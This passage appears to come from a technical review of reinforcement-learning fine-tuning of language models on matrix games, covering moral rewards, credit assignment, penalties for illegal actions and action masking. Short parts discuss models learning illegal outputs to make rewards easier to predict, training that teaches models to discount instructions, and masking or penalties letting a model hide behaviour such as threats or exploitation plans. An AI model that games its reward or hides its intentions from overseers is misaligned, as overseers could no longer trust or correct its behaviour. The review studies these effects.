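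The penalty for defecting has to be larger than the gain from defecting. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, any penalty above 1 is enough. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so a penalty of 1.5 would make cooperating the better choice only against a defector. The payoffs would then be 3.5, 3, −0.5 and 0, which is a game of chicken.

Under all of these rewards, the prompt still showed the original matrix and asked for the highest possible score, so the moral rewards often rewarded the model for not doing what the prompt asked. This could teach a model to discount instructions in other settings, a side effect that Tennant and colleagues did not design their tests to detect.

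### What the models learned

Tennant and colleagues trained five models with each reward. Against tit-for-tat, the models rewarded with the game's payoffs learned to defect almost every time, and swapping the two labels before training made only a small difference early on. The utilitarian models learned to cooperate, but took longer than the others to settle on a policy.

The deontological models soon stopped defecting almost entirely against opponents that had previously cooperated. They also came to prefer cooperation in general, although their reward was the same for both moves after an opponent defected. This is probably because the prompts for different histories share nearly all their text, so an update that makes "action1" more likely after one history also makes it more likely after another. In later tests with new labels and an opponent that moved at random, the same models mostly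 defected after the opponent defected. The reward favors neither habit, so a designer who cares about how the model treats defectors would have to include that in the reward.

The models with the combined reward cooperated and defected equally often, but avoided defecting against a previous cooperator. Two tit-for-tat players would produce this pattern. They keep cooperating if they start from mutual cooperation, keep defecting if they start from mutual defection, and take turns defecting if they start from a mismatch. When all four starting points are equally common, each player cooperates in half of the rounds. Tennant and colleagues started their episodes from random histories, so the models had probably learned something close to tit-for-tat.

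Training two models against each other gave similar results, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards. Tennant and colleagues also trained some models on the game's payoffs for 500 episodes and then switched to a moral reward for another 500. These models became more cooperative, but at the end of training they still cooperated less than models that received a moral reward throughout. In later tests the two groups played similarly.

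### Whether the lesson carries over

Tennant and colleagues tested the models on the other four games with new action labels, "action3" and "action4", to see whether the models had learned a value or just a response to one prompt. They measured moral regret, the difference between the moral reward a model received and the most it could have received.

The deontological models had very little regret in any of the games because they almost never defected against a previous cooperator. The utilitarian models did just as well by this measure, since a player who always cooperates can't break the norm. They cooperated even where mutual defection gives the highest payoff, which is unsurprising because cooperating always maximises the players' total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, and training gave them no reason to learn a more precise rule.

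A further test casts more doubt on the transfer. Tennant and colleagues reused the training labels but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" now stood for cooperate. The models trained on the game's payoffs then appeared very moral, and the morally trained ones looked worse. Each had kept choosing the label that training had rewarded, even though the matrix in the prompt now gave it the opposite meaning.

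The tests with new labels don't rule out a similar shortcut. "Action3" stood for cooperate and "action4" for defect, so cooperation still had the lower number and the first row of the table. A model that had only learned to pick the lower-numbered label would have seemed to apply its moral training in all five games. Tennant and colleagues raise this possibility when discussing prompts that mention a game and the two labels but no payoffs. On these prompts, most of the trained models still answered with one of the labels over 80% of the time, and the deontological models were very likely to choose "action3".

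Other results suggest that the models had learned more than a preference for one label. They behaved much the same when the prompt gave the payoffs in sentences instead of a table, and when Tennant and colleagues reversed only the rows or only the columns. But when both rows and columns were reversed, the models trained on game payoffs cooperated as often as they had previously defected. The layout would not affect a model that worked out its answer from the payoffs. When the prompt left out the payoffs, even if it named the prisoner's dilemma, choices moved closer to random but still leaned in the direction of the training.

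The evidence that these small models learned a general moral value is therefore mixed at best. A better training set-up would change which label means "cooperate" from one game to the next, so that no label or position is reliably the right answer. Tennant and colleagues varied the order of the labels in the instructions, but kept their meanings and the layout of the table fixed. *GIFT* partly implements the better set-up through random sign changes, which swap the roles of the two moves in the prisoner's dilemma.

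### Rewarding one player for cooperation

A designer may control only one of the two players. Garcia Segura and colleagues studied this case by raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 for one player, the shaper, while the opponent kept the ordinary matrix. The shaper then does best when both cooperate, but the opponent still earns more in any single round by defecting.

Changing the payoff did not produce cooperation on its own. When both players were independent learners, every run with this matrix ended in mutual defection, with 1.00 points each. When the player with the higher payoff was a shaper, every run reached cooperation. The shaper earned 5.88 points per round and the opponent 2.86, which means that both cooperated in about 95% of rounds and the shaper defected while the opponent cooperated in most of the rest.

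The table of rewards above shows why rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs instead leads to an equilibrium where it cooperates and the opponent defects. When the opponent defects, the shaper earns 4 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so punishing the opponent lowers the shaper's reward by 2. The opponent still receives only its own payoff, so against a player who always cooperates, it earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

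The 6-point reward avoids this. Against a defector, a shaper with that reward earns nothing by cooperating and 1 point by defecting, so it still has a reason to retaliate. Both rewards make mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome, but under the sum, punishing a defector lowers the shaper's reward for that round. A patient player could in principle accept that loss to teach the opponent to cooperate. Garcia Segura and colleagues mention the sum only briefly and give no training figures, so it is unclear whether a shaper would learn to do so.

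Rewarding both players with the sum of their rewards removes the conflict between them during training, but the resulting models may later meet opponents with different goals. Piche and colleagues tested this in a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

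The best joint outcome is to give all the coins to whoever values them more, which averages 50 points per player per round. Players who always ask for everything average 27.5. Models trained on the sum of both players' payoffs cooperated almost perfectly with each other, earning 49.9, while models trained on their own payoffs earned 27.5 with each other. When Piche and colleagues paired the two kinds, the models trained on the sum had little protection against their selfish partners, earning only 17.5 while the partners earned 50.6.

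### Credit for later rounds

The same payoffs can train different behavior depending on how far ahead the algorithm counts payoffs when it credits a move. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a model that cooperates with a tit-for-tat opponent instead of defecting earns 1 point less now and 3 points more in the next round, so it comes out ahead only if the next round counts for more than a third as much as this one. If the algorithm credits each move only with its immediate payoff, it favors defection even when the opponent reciprocates perfectly, because the benefit of cooperating is credited to the next move.

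Tennant and colleagues don't explain how they credited moves across rounds. They used TRL's PPO implementation with mostly default settings, and the slightly later version that Garcia Segura and colleagues used credits only immediate rewards by default. Tennant and colleagues' models therefore probably received credit only for the current round.

This would explain why the models defected against tit-for-tat. Tennant and colleagues call this result a classic Nash equilibrium, which correctly describes mutual defection in a single round but not constant defection against an opponent who reciprocates. Each moral reward depends only on the current round and the opponent's previous move, and each makes it immediately better to cooperate with an opponent who has just cooperated. The moral models could therefore have succeeded by learning from immediate rewards alone, so their success doesn't show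 that they learned to cooperate for the sake of later rounds.

The other two groups do give credit for later rounds. Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper learns from its total reward over five consecutive games. Its opponent updates its weights after each game, so the shaper can learn how its moves affect the opponent's training.

Independent learners still ended in mutual defection in both studies. One reason may be the starting probabilities in the table of letter pairs. With "H" and "K", a model that has just cooperated will cooperate again 89% of the time whether its opponent cooperated or defected, so defecting against it does not reduce its cooperation in the next round. With the other two pairs, defecting against a cooperating model makes it much more likely to cooperate next time. Even a learner that gives full weight to later rounds would get more reward by defecting against an opponent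 like this.

Models trained on their own payoffs against a reciprocating opponent learned to cooperate in one study and to defect in another. Piche and colleagues' models learned to cooperate in Trust-and-Split against a fixed opponent that cooperates with cooperators and punishes greed. Tennant and colleagues' models also faced a reciprocating opponent but learned to defect. The studies used different models, games and algorithms, so the comparison is not clean, but the results are what one would expect if the difference came from crediting actions with payoffs from later rounds. Training the same model against tit-for-tat with and without that credit would test this with little compute.

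Piche and colleagues produced their reciprocating opponent with a method called Advantage Alignment, which leaves the payoffs alone and changes the credit. In round t, a move receives

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …],

where A₁ is the model's own advantage, A₂ is the opponent's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum in brackets is positive if the model has done better than average in recent rounds and negative if it has done worse. For the prisoner's dilemma, they set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. Suppose there has been one earlier round, and the model's advantage in it was −1 because the opponent defected. A move that now gives the opponent an advantage of +1 loses about 0.4 in credit. If the earlier advantage had been +1, the same move would gain about 0.4. Training therefore encourages the model to help an opponent after good rounds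 and to withhold help after bad ones.

Across three runs per condition, models trained this way averaged 2.96 points per round when playing each other in the prisoner's dilemma, while models trained without the extra term averaged 1.0. However, one of eight runs in this game became unstable. The method also needs the opponent's advantages during training, much as the utilitarian reward needs the opponent's payoffs.

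## The case for penalising illegal actions, mildly or heavily

Researchers who penalise illegal actions let the model output anything, then give it a low reward if the output is not a legal move, so that it should learn through training to make only legal moves. These researchers disagree about how low the reward should be. Those who favour a mild penalty set the reward just below the worst payoff in the game, which they consider enough to make an illegal action unattractive. Those who favour a heavy penalty argue that a model has to make legal moves before it can learn to make good ones, so the penalty should be larger than anything at stake in the game.

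### Mapping tokens to moves

Garcia Segura and colleagues give the most explicit account of the mild view. In their prisoner's dilemma, the token "C" counts as cooperating, "D" as defecting and every other token as a null action, their name for an illegal action. They also considered dividing the whole vocabulary between the two moves, which would make every output legal and remove the need for a penalty. But unrelated tokens would then count as the same move. For example, "banana" and "seven" might both mean cooperate, while "purple" meant defect. The model would have to learn this arbitrary code, which is irrelevant to strategy, as well as the game.

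A designer could make the mapping accept "c" and "Cooperate" as well as "C". Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that a second language model could also do the mapping, by reading a free-text answer and deciding which move it expresses. They chose exact matches for simplicity. A looser mapping reduces the number of illegal actions before any penalty applies, so the rate of illegal actions in an experiment depends partly on how strict the mapping is.

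### The augmented payoff matrix

A third action adds a row and a column to the payoff matrix. The following table shows the expanded matrix for the prisoner's dilemma, with only the learner's own reward in each cell.

| Learner's action | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent's action is illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | Discarded |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 | Discarded |
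| **Illegal action** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The four cells for legal moves are the same as in the original game. A player who produces an illegal action gets r_null, here −1, whatever the opponent does. If the learner makes a legal move and the opponent doesn't, the environment drops the round from the learner's training data. The opponent still learns from its own −1. Neither player's history includes the round, so it doesn't appear in later prompts.

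Garcia Segura and colleagues discard these rounds because they carry no useful information about the learner's move. Giving the learner zero points would have a different effect, since a cooperator gets zero when the opponent defects. An agent that received zero whenever its opponent produced a stray punctuation mark would learn from an event unrelated to its own choice.

The disadvantage is that a learner loses data because of its opponent's mistakes. This hardly matters if the opponent takes an illegal action in 2% of rounds, but if it does so in half of them, as might happen with a poor prompt early in training, the learner loses half its data.

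### One point below the worst payoff

Garcia Segura and colleagues always set r_null one point below the lowest payoff in the game. This gives

- −1 in the prisoner's dilemma, including the version that pays one player 6 for mutual cooperation
- −1 in the stag hunt
- −2 in matching pennies
- −6 in chicken.

They state this rule without defending it, but the reasoning is easy to infer. An illegal action always gets a lower payoff than either legal move could have earned, and the penalty is no larger than that requires.

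The same one-point gap can be large or small compared with the payoffs. It is 25% of the range between the best and worst payoffs in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, 50% in matching pennies and 12.5% in chicken. Rescaling the payoffs also changes this percentage. Piche and colleagues divide their prisoner's dilemma payoffs by five to make them run from 0 to 1, so a one-point gap there would equal the whole range. With payoffs from 0 to 100, it would be 1% of the range. A designer who wants the penalty to have the same relative size in every game could set the gap as a fraction of the range.

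Comparing r_null with the worst payoff can also make a penalty look milder than it is. A player who swerves in chicken never gets less than 1, so a player who replaces a swerve with an illegal action loses at least 7 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who replaces a defection with an illegal action can lose as little as 2. The chicken penalty is larger because r_null has to be below the −5 payoff for a crash, even though a careful player never crashes.

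### How many illegal actions remain

The mild penalty left few illegal actions after training. Garcia Segura and colleagues report illegal-action rates of 2% in the prisoner's dilemma, about 2% in the version with the higher cooperation payoff, 1% in chicken, and 0.1% in both matching pennies and the stag hunt. Between 0% and 2% of rounds included an illegal action when they changed the opponent's labels, and between 0% and 4% did when they changed the layout of the prompt or the order of the moves.

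They exclude these rounds from the average payoffs they report, which makes the averages slightly too high as a measure of total reward. With a prompt that showed the payoffs as a table, for example, the shaper averaged 3.50 points in the prisoner's dilemma. Even if 4% of its actions were illegal, counting them at −1 each would lower the average only to 3.32. The shaper would still earn more than the 3 points for mutual cooperation, so the exclusion doesn't undermine the main result.

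The size of the penalty does not explain why some games had more illegal actions than others. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt have the same penalty (r_null) and the same payoff range, yet the rate of illegal actions was about twenty times higher in the prisoner's dilemma. The rate was about 2% in both versions of the prisoner's dilemma, although the shaper exploited its opponent in one and cooperated in the other. These two versions share a prompt and the labels "C" and "D", so the wording may matter more than the penalty, though five games are too few to be sure.

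The penalty also failed to stop some independent learners from producing many illegal actions under the default settings. Garcia Segura and colleagues responded by lowering the learning rate, making fewer passes over each batch of data and scaling the rewards, but they didn't raise the penalty. In effect, they treated the illegal actions as a sign of unstable training rather than of too small a penalty.

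Garcia Segura and colleagues found that their shapers sometimes learned to produce illegal tokens simply because this made the reward easier to predict. A shaper has to predict its total reward over as many as 100 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, that total can be anything from 0 to 400 if every action is legal, but is always −100 if every action is illegal. PPO trains the value function alongside the policy, and here the two share most of their trainable weights, so an update that improves the prediction of future reward can also change the model's outputs.

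They fixed this by giving the prediction error a much lower weight in training: 0.2 for most independent learners and 0.001 in most of the shaper experiments. A heavier penalty probably would not have solved the problem, because a constant −10 is just as predictable as a constant −1.

### The same penalty for every reward

Tennant and colleagues used r_null = −6 for all of their models, whether the reward was the game's payoff or a moral one. The rewards have different ranges, so the penalty's relative size differs between models. The last column of this table shows what r_null would have been under the one-point rule.

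| Reward | Legal rewards run from | Gap between −6 and the worst legal reward | Gap as a multiple of the range | r_null under the one-point rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game payoff | 0 to 4 | 6 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Deontological | −3 to 0 | 3 | 1.0 | −4 |
| Utilitarian | 2 to 6 | 8 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Combined | −2 to 4 | 4 | 0.7 | −3 |

A fixed penalty is simple, but it makes the rewards harder to compare. The gap between the penalty and the lowest legal reward is 8 points for the utilitarian models and 3 for the deontological ones, so any difference in how the two groups trained could come partly from the penalty. The one-point rule would have kept this gap constant, but it would have given the utilitarian models a positive reward for an illegal action. That reward could still work as a penalty, because the model learns from how an action compares with the alternatives, and every legal move would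 have earned at least 2.

Tennant and colleagues tried penalties of −6, −15 and −100. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 4, so −100 is 25 times the payoff range below the worst legal payoff. Their most stable combination of settings used −6, but this is only weak evidence against extreme penalties, because they changed several other settings too. They didn't test anything as mild as −1.

In the experiments, an illegal action doesn't change the record of previous moves that the opponent responds to. If the model cooperates and then produces an illegal action, a tit-for-tat opponent should therefore keep cooperating, so the model's only penalty is r_null.

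A penalty of any size may not help much if the model never produces a legal move, as happened in about one in six of the early runs. Every answer then receives −6, so the model can't learn which answer would have been better. The prompt has to get the model to answer legally at least some of the time before the penalty can do much.

### Ending the game

Work on longer games uses heavier penalties. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model by having it play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card poker game) and Mini Hanabi (a small version of a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards). The model writes out its reasoning before it names a move. It earns 0.05 points for each validly formatted action. If it makes an invalid one, it loses 10 points and the game ends.

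The rewards for playing well are much smaller than the penalty. A win at tic-tac-toe is worth 2 points and a loss −2, a poker player can win or lose up to 2 chips, and the two Hanabi players share between 0 and 4 points. Each game's rewards have a range of 4, and the penalty is two and a half times as large. The bonus for valid formatting is smaller still. A tic-tac-toe player makes at most five moves, so the bonus adds at most 0.25 points, an eighth of the reward for winning.

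He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, use the same penalty and bonus in the same three games. They leave the tic-tac-toe rewards at 1 and −1, which makes the penalty five times the range in that game. They also warn the model in the prompt that a badly formatted or overlong answer means immediate loss. Garcia Segura and colleagues, like Tennant and colleagues, tell the model in the prompt which labels to use but don't mention a penalty, so the model can learn about it only through training.

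The two papers' agreement on −10 is weaker support for that value than it might seem, because He and colleagues probably adopted an existing design rather than finding independently that −10 works best. They reuse Yuan and colleagues' descriptions of the games, and both teams say they follow DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, in rewarding correct formatting.

### Why longer games might need more

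A heavy penalty makes more sense in these games than in a matrix game with one-token answers, because a long answer can go wrong in more ways. He et al. ask the model to summarise the situation, fill in several labelled fields about its own and its opponent's intentions, close its reasoning with a tag and put the move inside another pair of tags.

In a turn-based game such as tic-tac-toe, the next player can't move until the current one has, whereas in a matrix game the environment can discard a round with an illegal action and start another. If the environment instead ends the game after an illegal action, the penalty has to be worse than any defeat the model could avoid by breaking the rules. If a tic-tac-toe player is certain to lose 2 points and an illegal action ends the game with a 1-point penalty, the illegal action is the better choice. A 10-point penalty would make it always worse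 than losing.

A low rate of illegal actions also matters more when one mistake ends the game. At the 2% rate from the prisoner's dilemma, a player has about a 33% chance of taking at least one illegal action in 20 rounds, if rounds are independent. Garcia Segura and colleagues could ignore the rounds with illegal actions. If each mistake had ended the game, that player alone would have ended about a third of the games early.

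A heavy penalty evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning to play well. Yuan and colleagues report a gain of 28.7% in Leduc hold'em, a larger poker game that was not part of training, and He and colleagues report an average gain of 22.1% across several games. But neither figure comes from a comparison of penalties, so a smaller penalty might have worked equally well.

He and colleagues also argue that formatting rewards have little to do with the logic of a game. These rewards ensure that an answer has the right structure, but a well-formatted move can still be a bad one. He and colleagues therefore add a separate score for how well each player's reasoning matches the opponent's actual thinking and subsequent move.

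### Playing a random move instead

The game can also continue after a heavy penalty. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) trained Gemma 2 models on tic-tac-toe and on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. The model can reason freely as long as it writes its choice in a simple format. If the environment can't extract a valid action from the answer, it plays a random one and adds −5 to that action's reward.

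Schmied and colleagues normalise the game rewards so that the penalty doesn't have too much influence. Even so, if the normalised rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is five standard deviations. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, equally common, that would be 7.9 points. A random move earns an average of 3.5 points against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector, so an illegal action would be worth about −4.4 and −7.4 points respectively.

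The offender's reward would then depend on the opponent, so the row for illegal actions in the augmented matrix would no longer be constant. The opponent would also respond to a move that the model didn't choose. Against tit-for-tat, an unparseable answer could count as a defection and lead the opponent to defect in the next round. The method keeps the game going and preserves the other player's data, but it adds noise to a game whose strategies depend on reciprocity.

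Schmied and colleagues' results also suggest that a penalty may not be enough on its own. Training raised their smallest model's average score against a random tic-tac-toe player from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 is a loss, but they found that high performance depended on listing the currently legal moves in the prompt. In tic-tac-toe, the set of legal moves shrinks as the board fills, so a model can follow the format and still choose an occupied square. This can't happen in a two-move matrix game, because the same two moves are legal in every round.

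### Forfeits and win rates

When an illegal action forfeits the game, win rates become harder to interpret. A model that forfeits three-quarters of its games before training and wins half of those it finishes wins one game in eight. If training stops the forfeits and changes nothing else, the model wins half its games without having learned any strategy. Researchers who report gains from training on a game should therefore give the forfeit rate alongside the score, and ideally also the score in games that ended normally.

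### Comparing the designs

The designs differ in how they apply the penalty as well as in its size. Where r_null replaces the payoff, the relative size in the table is how far r_null falls below the worst legal reward. Where the environment adds the penalty to the other rewards, it is the size of the penalty itself.

| Design | Penalty | Size relative to the payoff range | Replaces or adds to the payoff | What happens to the opponent and the game |
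|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | −1, −2 or −6, depending on the game | 0.1 to 0.5 times | Replaces | The environment discards the opponent's round, and the game continues |
| Tennant and colleagues | −6 | 0.7 to 2 times | Replaces | The opponent doesn't see the illegal action, and the game continues |
| Yuan and colleagues | −10 | 2.5 times | Adds | The game ends |
| He and colleagues | −10 | 2.5 to 5 times | Adds | The game ends |
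| Schmied and colleagues | −5 | About 5 standard deviations of the game's reward | Adds | The opponent faces a random move, and the game continues |

The same penalty can be mild in one game and heavy in another. Garcia Segura and colleagues' −6 in chicken follows the mild rule, while Tennant and colleagues' −6 in the prisoner's dilemma puts an illegal action one and a half times the payoff range below the worst legal move. A penalty that replaces the payoff also works differently from one that the environment adds to it. In Mini Hanabi, a player who makes an illegal move after the pair has scored 3 points keeps the credit for those points but loses 10, and both players lose the chance of scoring the fourth.

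For matrix games with short answers, the available evidence favours starting with a mild penalty. Garcia Segura and colleagues reached low rates of illegal actions with one, and when illegal actions became common, changing the training settings brought them under control. The argument for −10 is more convincing when an illegal action ends the game, but the designer of a matrix game can avoid that rule. None of these results comes from an experiment that changed only r_null. Training the same model on the same prompt with penalties of −1, −6 and −10 would test the effect directly, and would take little compute with a two-billion-parameter model and one-token answers.

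## The case for making illegal actions impossible

A penalty works only after the model has produced illegal actions and received low rewards for them. Masking removes those actions before the model samples a token, so every round gives a legal move and a payoff from the matrix. The designer doesn't have to choose r_null or discard any rounds. Some of Garcia Segura and colleagues' shapers learned to output illegal tokens because doing so made their reward easier to predict, and masking prevents this too.

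### Masking with three tokens

Suppose the whole vocabulary is "C", "D" and "The", and only the first two are moves. The model gives each token a raw score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three.

| Token | Raw score | Probability without the mask | Score after masking | Probability with the mask |
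|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.731 |
| D | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.269 |
| The | 0 | 0.090 | −100,000,000 | 0 |

The mask replaces the illegal token's score with a huge negative number, which makes its probability effectively zero. The other two probabilities grow until they sum to one, but "C" remains 2.7 times as likely as "D".

Suppose the model draws "D" and the move has an advantage of +1. The update pushes the drawn token's score up in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. Without the mask, the pushes are −0.665 for "C", +0.755 for "D" and −0.090 for "The". With the mask, they are −0.731, +0.731 and 0. The illegal token gets no push because the mask replaces its score with a constant, so a small change in the raw score would not affect the output.

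Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the learning rule remains valid when a mask changes the probabilities in this way. The mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked probabilities therefore form their own policy, and the masked gradient is the correct gradient for that policy.

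The proof assumes that sampling and the update use the same masked probabilities. Huang and Ontañón also tested a naive version that samples with the mask but calculates the update without it. With this version, the policy changed far more between updates, and on the largest map tested, the agents took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for proper masking.

This mistake is easy to make with language models because one program often generates the text while another calculates the update. If only the first program applies the mask, a move's unmasked probability divided by its masked probability equals the total raw probability of the legal tokens, which is 0.91 in the example. PPO would treat this ratio as a change in the policy, although the weights are the same. If the legal tokens had less than 80% of the raw probability, the ratio would start below PPO's usual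 clipping range, and PPO would ignore any move that did worse than the baseline.

### Answers longer than one token

When an answer is longer than one token, constrained decoding applies a new mask at each step. If the labels "action1" and "action2" each split into "action" and a digit, the first mask allows only "action" and the second allows only "1" and "2". If the model reasons before it answers, the designer can apply the masks to the final label alone.

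Garcia Segura and colleagues decided against masking, arguing in part that it can alter the scores in unexpected ways. They give no example, and with single-token labels like theirs, the mask exactly preserves the ratio between the two moves' probabilities. The same is true of "action1" and "action2", because the model chooses between the moves in a single step. But the objection is correct for some longer labels.

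Suppose the label "cooperate" splits into the tokens "co" and "operate", and "defect" splits into "def" and "ect". The model starts with "co" half the time, but "operate" follows only 10% of the time because the model usually writes some other word. It starts with "def" 20% of the time, and "ect" follows 90% of the time. The full words therefore have probabilities of 0.05 for "cooperate" and 0.18 for "defect", so the model cooperates in 22% of its legal answers. Constrained decoding makes the model choose between "co" and "def" and then finish the word, so it cooperates with probability 0.5/0.7, or 71% of the time.

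Rejection sampling avoids this distortion by letting the model answer freely and redrawing until the answer is legal. It would give the correct 22% here, and the same probabilities as masking when each label is a single token. Garcia Segura and colleagues object that it takes more computing time. If a share p of answers is illegal, the average number of draws is 1/(1 − p), which is 1.04 when 4% are illegal, the highest rate they report for their trained agents. The extra computing time becomes serious only if the model rarely gives a legal answer. If 99% of answers are illegal, for example, it takes 100 draws on average.

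### Where penalties failed

Huang and Ontañón compared penalties and masking in a simple real-time strategy game. The agent earns one point when a worker harvests a resource and another when the worker returns it to base. To act, the agent selects a unit by its location on the map, and usually only two locations contain a unit it can use. A random choice of location is therefore legal 12.5% of the time on a 4-by-4 map but only about 0.35% of the time on a 24-by-24 map.

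The agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps on four map sizes, with four runs per condition. The penalty for an illegal action was 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1, added to the normal reward. The mask covered only the choice of unit and attack target, so the agents could still make some other illegal choices.

| Map | Average score with the best penalty | Average score with a penalty of −1 | Average score with masking | Share of training needed to solve the task with masking |
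|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 9% |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 11% |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 40 | 11% |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 18% |

On the three larger maps, most of the penalised agents learned not to select illegal units but harvested almost nothing. Huang and Ontañón suggest that the penalty of −1 discouraged exploration. This is evidence against the view that agents under a heavy penalty learn the rules first and good play afterwards, at least in a game where legal moves are rare and rewards are hard to find.

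In a matrix game, by contrast, a language model reads the labels in its prompt and usually starts with most of its probability on them, and any legal move earns a payoff immediately. This is probably why small penalties worked for Garcia Segura and colleagues. The comparison is more relevant to the one in six early runs in which Tennant and colleagues' model never produced a legal token. A mask would have given those models payoffs to learn from in the first round.

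### Suppressing an action before it is needed

In many games, an action is illegal in most situations but essential in a few. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that training without a mask can make such an action very unlikely before the agent can first use it.

In their example, an agent has to walk down a corridor and descend a staircase at the end. In the corridor, descending is illegal and always worse than some legal action, so each update lowers its score. The network calculates that score from features, such as what is nearby, using the same weights in every situation. If the corridor and the staircase have similar features, lowering the score in the corridor also lowers it at the staircase. For example, if the two feature vectors each have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8, updates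 that lower the score for descending by 5 points in the corridor also lower it by 4 at the staircase. This divides the odds of descending there, relative to an action whose score stayed the same, by e⁴, or about 55.

For an agent that starts by choosing evenly among n actions, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that

probability of the action when it first becomes legal ≤ e^(−K) / n,

where K adds up the suppression from every update so far. Each update contributes more if the learning rate is higher, the features overlap more, the agent tries the illegal action more often, or the action does much worse than average. A heavier penalty should therefore speed up the suppression at first, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards. A bonus for varied choices prevents the probability from falling all the way to zero, but does not stop the suppression.

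The proof assumes fixed features, but a real network's features change during training. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore tested the effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, and in a MiniHack dungeon with 11. Without a mask, the probability of descending where it was legal fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of Craftax, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, the probability was between about 0.5 and 1.

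The agents eventually recovered most of the loss. In Craftax, the largest network ended with an average score of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In the simpler Craftax-Classic, it did slightly better without the mask. A smaller network gained more from masking, scoring 30.4 with a mask and 26.9 without. This is good evidence that illegal actions can slow learning in such games, but weaker evidence that they lower the final level of play.

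In a matrix game, both moves are legal in every round, so training never penalises a move as illegal in one round when it will be legal in the next. This could happen if a designer trains one model on several games with different labels. In a prisoner's dilemma with "C" and "D", for example, the environment penalises "S", which the model may need for "swerve" in a later game of chicken.

The same thing could happen outside the games. Words such as "I" or "Could" are illegal as moves but legal in almost any other conversation, and penalising them in the game might make the model less likely to explain itself or ask a question elsewhere. Masking doesn't directly lower the probability of these words. The risk from a penalty is probably small when illegal actions are rare, since the model is penalised only for tokens it samples, and the KL penalty should limit the risk further. But the theorem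 doesn't settle this for language models, because they don't start with equal probabilities for every token.

### Taking the mask away

A masked agent never has to learn which actions are legal. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) criticizes masks that only change the scores for this reason, since the agent still needs the mask after training. The paper also studies a version that sends a negative gradient to the illegal actions so that the network learns to avoid them.

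Removing the mask hurts some agents much more than others. Without it, Huang and Ontañón's agents selected an illegal unit between 64 and 165 times per game, but they still averaged between 17 and 34 points, well above the penalised agents on the larger maps. In Craftax, Zabounidis and colleagues' masked agents fell to −0.9 points with every network tested.

Zabounidis and colleagues reduced this dependence by also training the network to predict which actions were legal, so that the agent could use its own predictions as a mask. With the largest network, this agent scored 43.2 points, about the same as the 43.9 scored by an agent trained without any mask. If no mask will be available after training, their method makes learning more stable but does not improve the final score.

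A language model trained on a matrix game with a mask would probably still give mostly legal answers after the mask was removed, because the prompt lists the labels, but training would not have directly made illegal answers rarer. A researcher who only wants to know which equilibrium two models reach can keep the mask on permanently, but Tennant and colleagues wanted moral behaviour to carry over to other settings, where a mask with two labels would make no sense.

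### Hidden behaviour

Tennant and colleagues consider constrained generation too restrictive for their purposes, especially in safety-critical cases. They argue that fine-tuning a model on a restricted set of outputs may let it hide undesirable behaviour, citing Anwar and colleagues (2024).

A mask can hide a model's tendency to choose illegal actions. In the three-token example, if the raw score of "The" were 4.5 instead of 0, the model would choose it about 90% of the time without the mask. With the mask, the probabilities of "C" and "D" would still be 0.731 and 0.269. A researcher who saw only the moves could not tell this model from one that would nearly always choose a legal move without the mask.

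This part of the objection is easy to address because the software calculates the raw scores before it applies the mask. The researcher can record the total probability of illegal tokens in every round and occasionally let the model answer freely without training on the result. A free answer is more informative than the probability of one token, since an answer that starts with "I" could continue with "choose C" or "can't help with this".

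A harder problem is a tendency that the mask leaves in place and that reappears after training. Experiments that removed the mask show that behaviour outside it can remain untrained. However, those agents failed because they didn't know the rules, which is different from behaving well in the game and badly elsewhere. There is little direct evidence that masking in a matrix game makes a model behave well in the game but badly elsewhere.

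A penalty can also hide behaviour. If a model often answers with a threat or an explanation of how it plans to exploit its opponent, a penalty trains it to output a plain label instead, though its plan may stay the same. The researcher can still see the illegal answers early in training, before the penalty makes them rare, but only if the environment records the text and allows long enough answers. Garcia Segura and colleagues allow one token and Tennant and colleagues allow two, which is rarely enough to identify a threat, a plan or a refusal.

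### Refusals and questions

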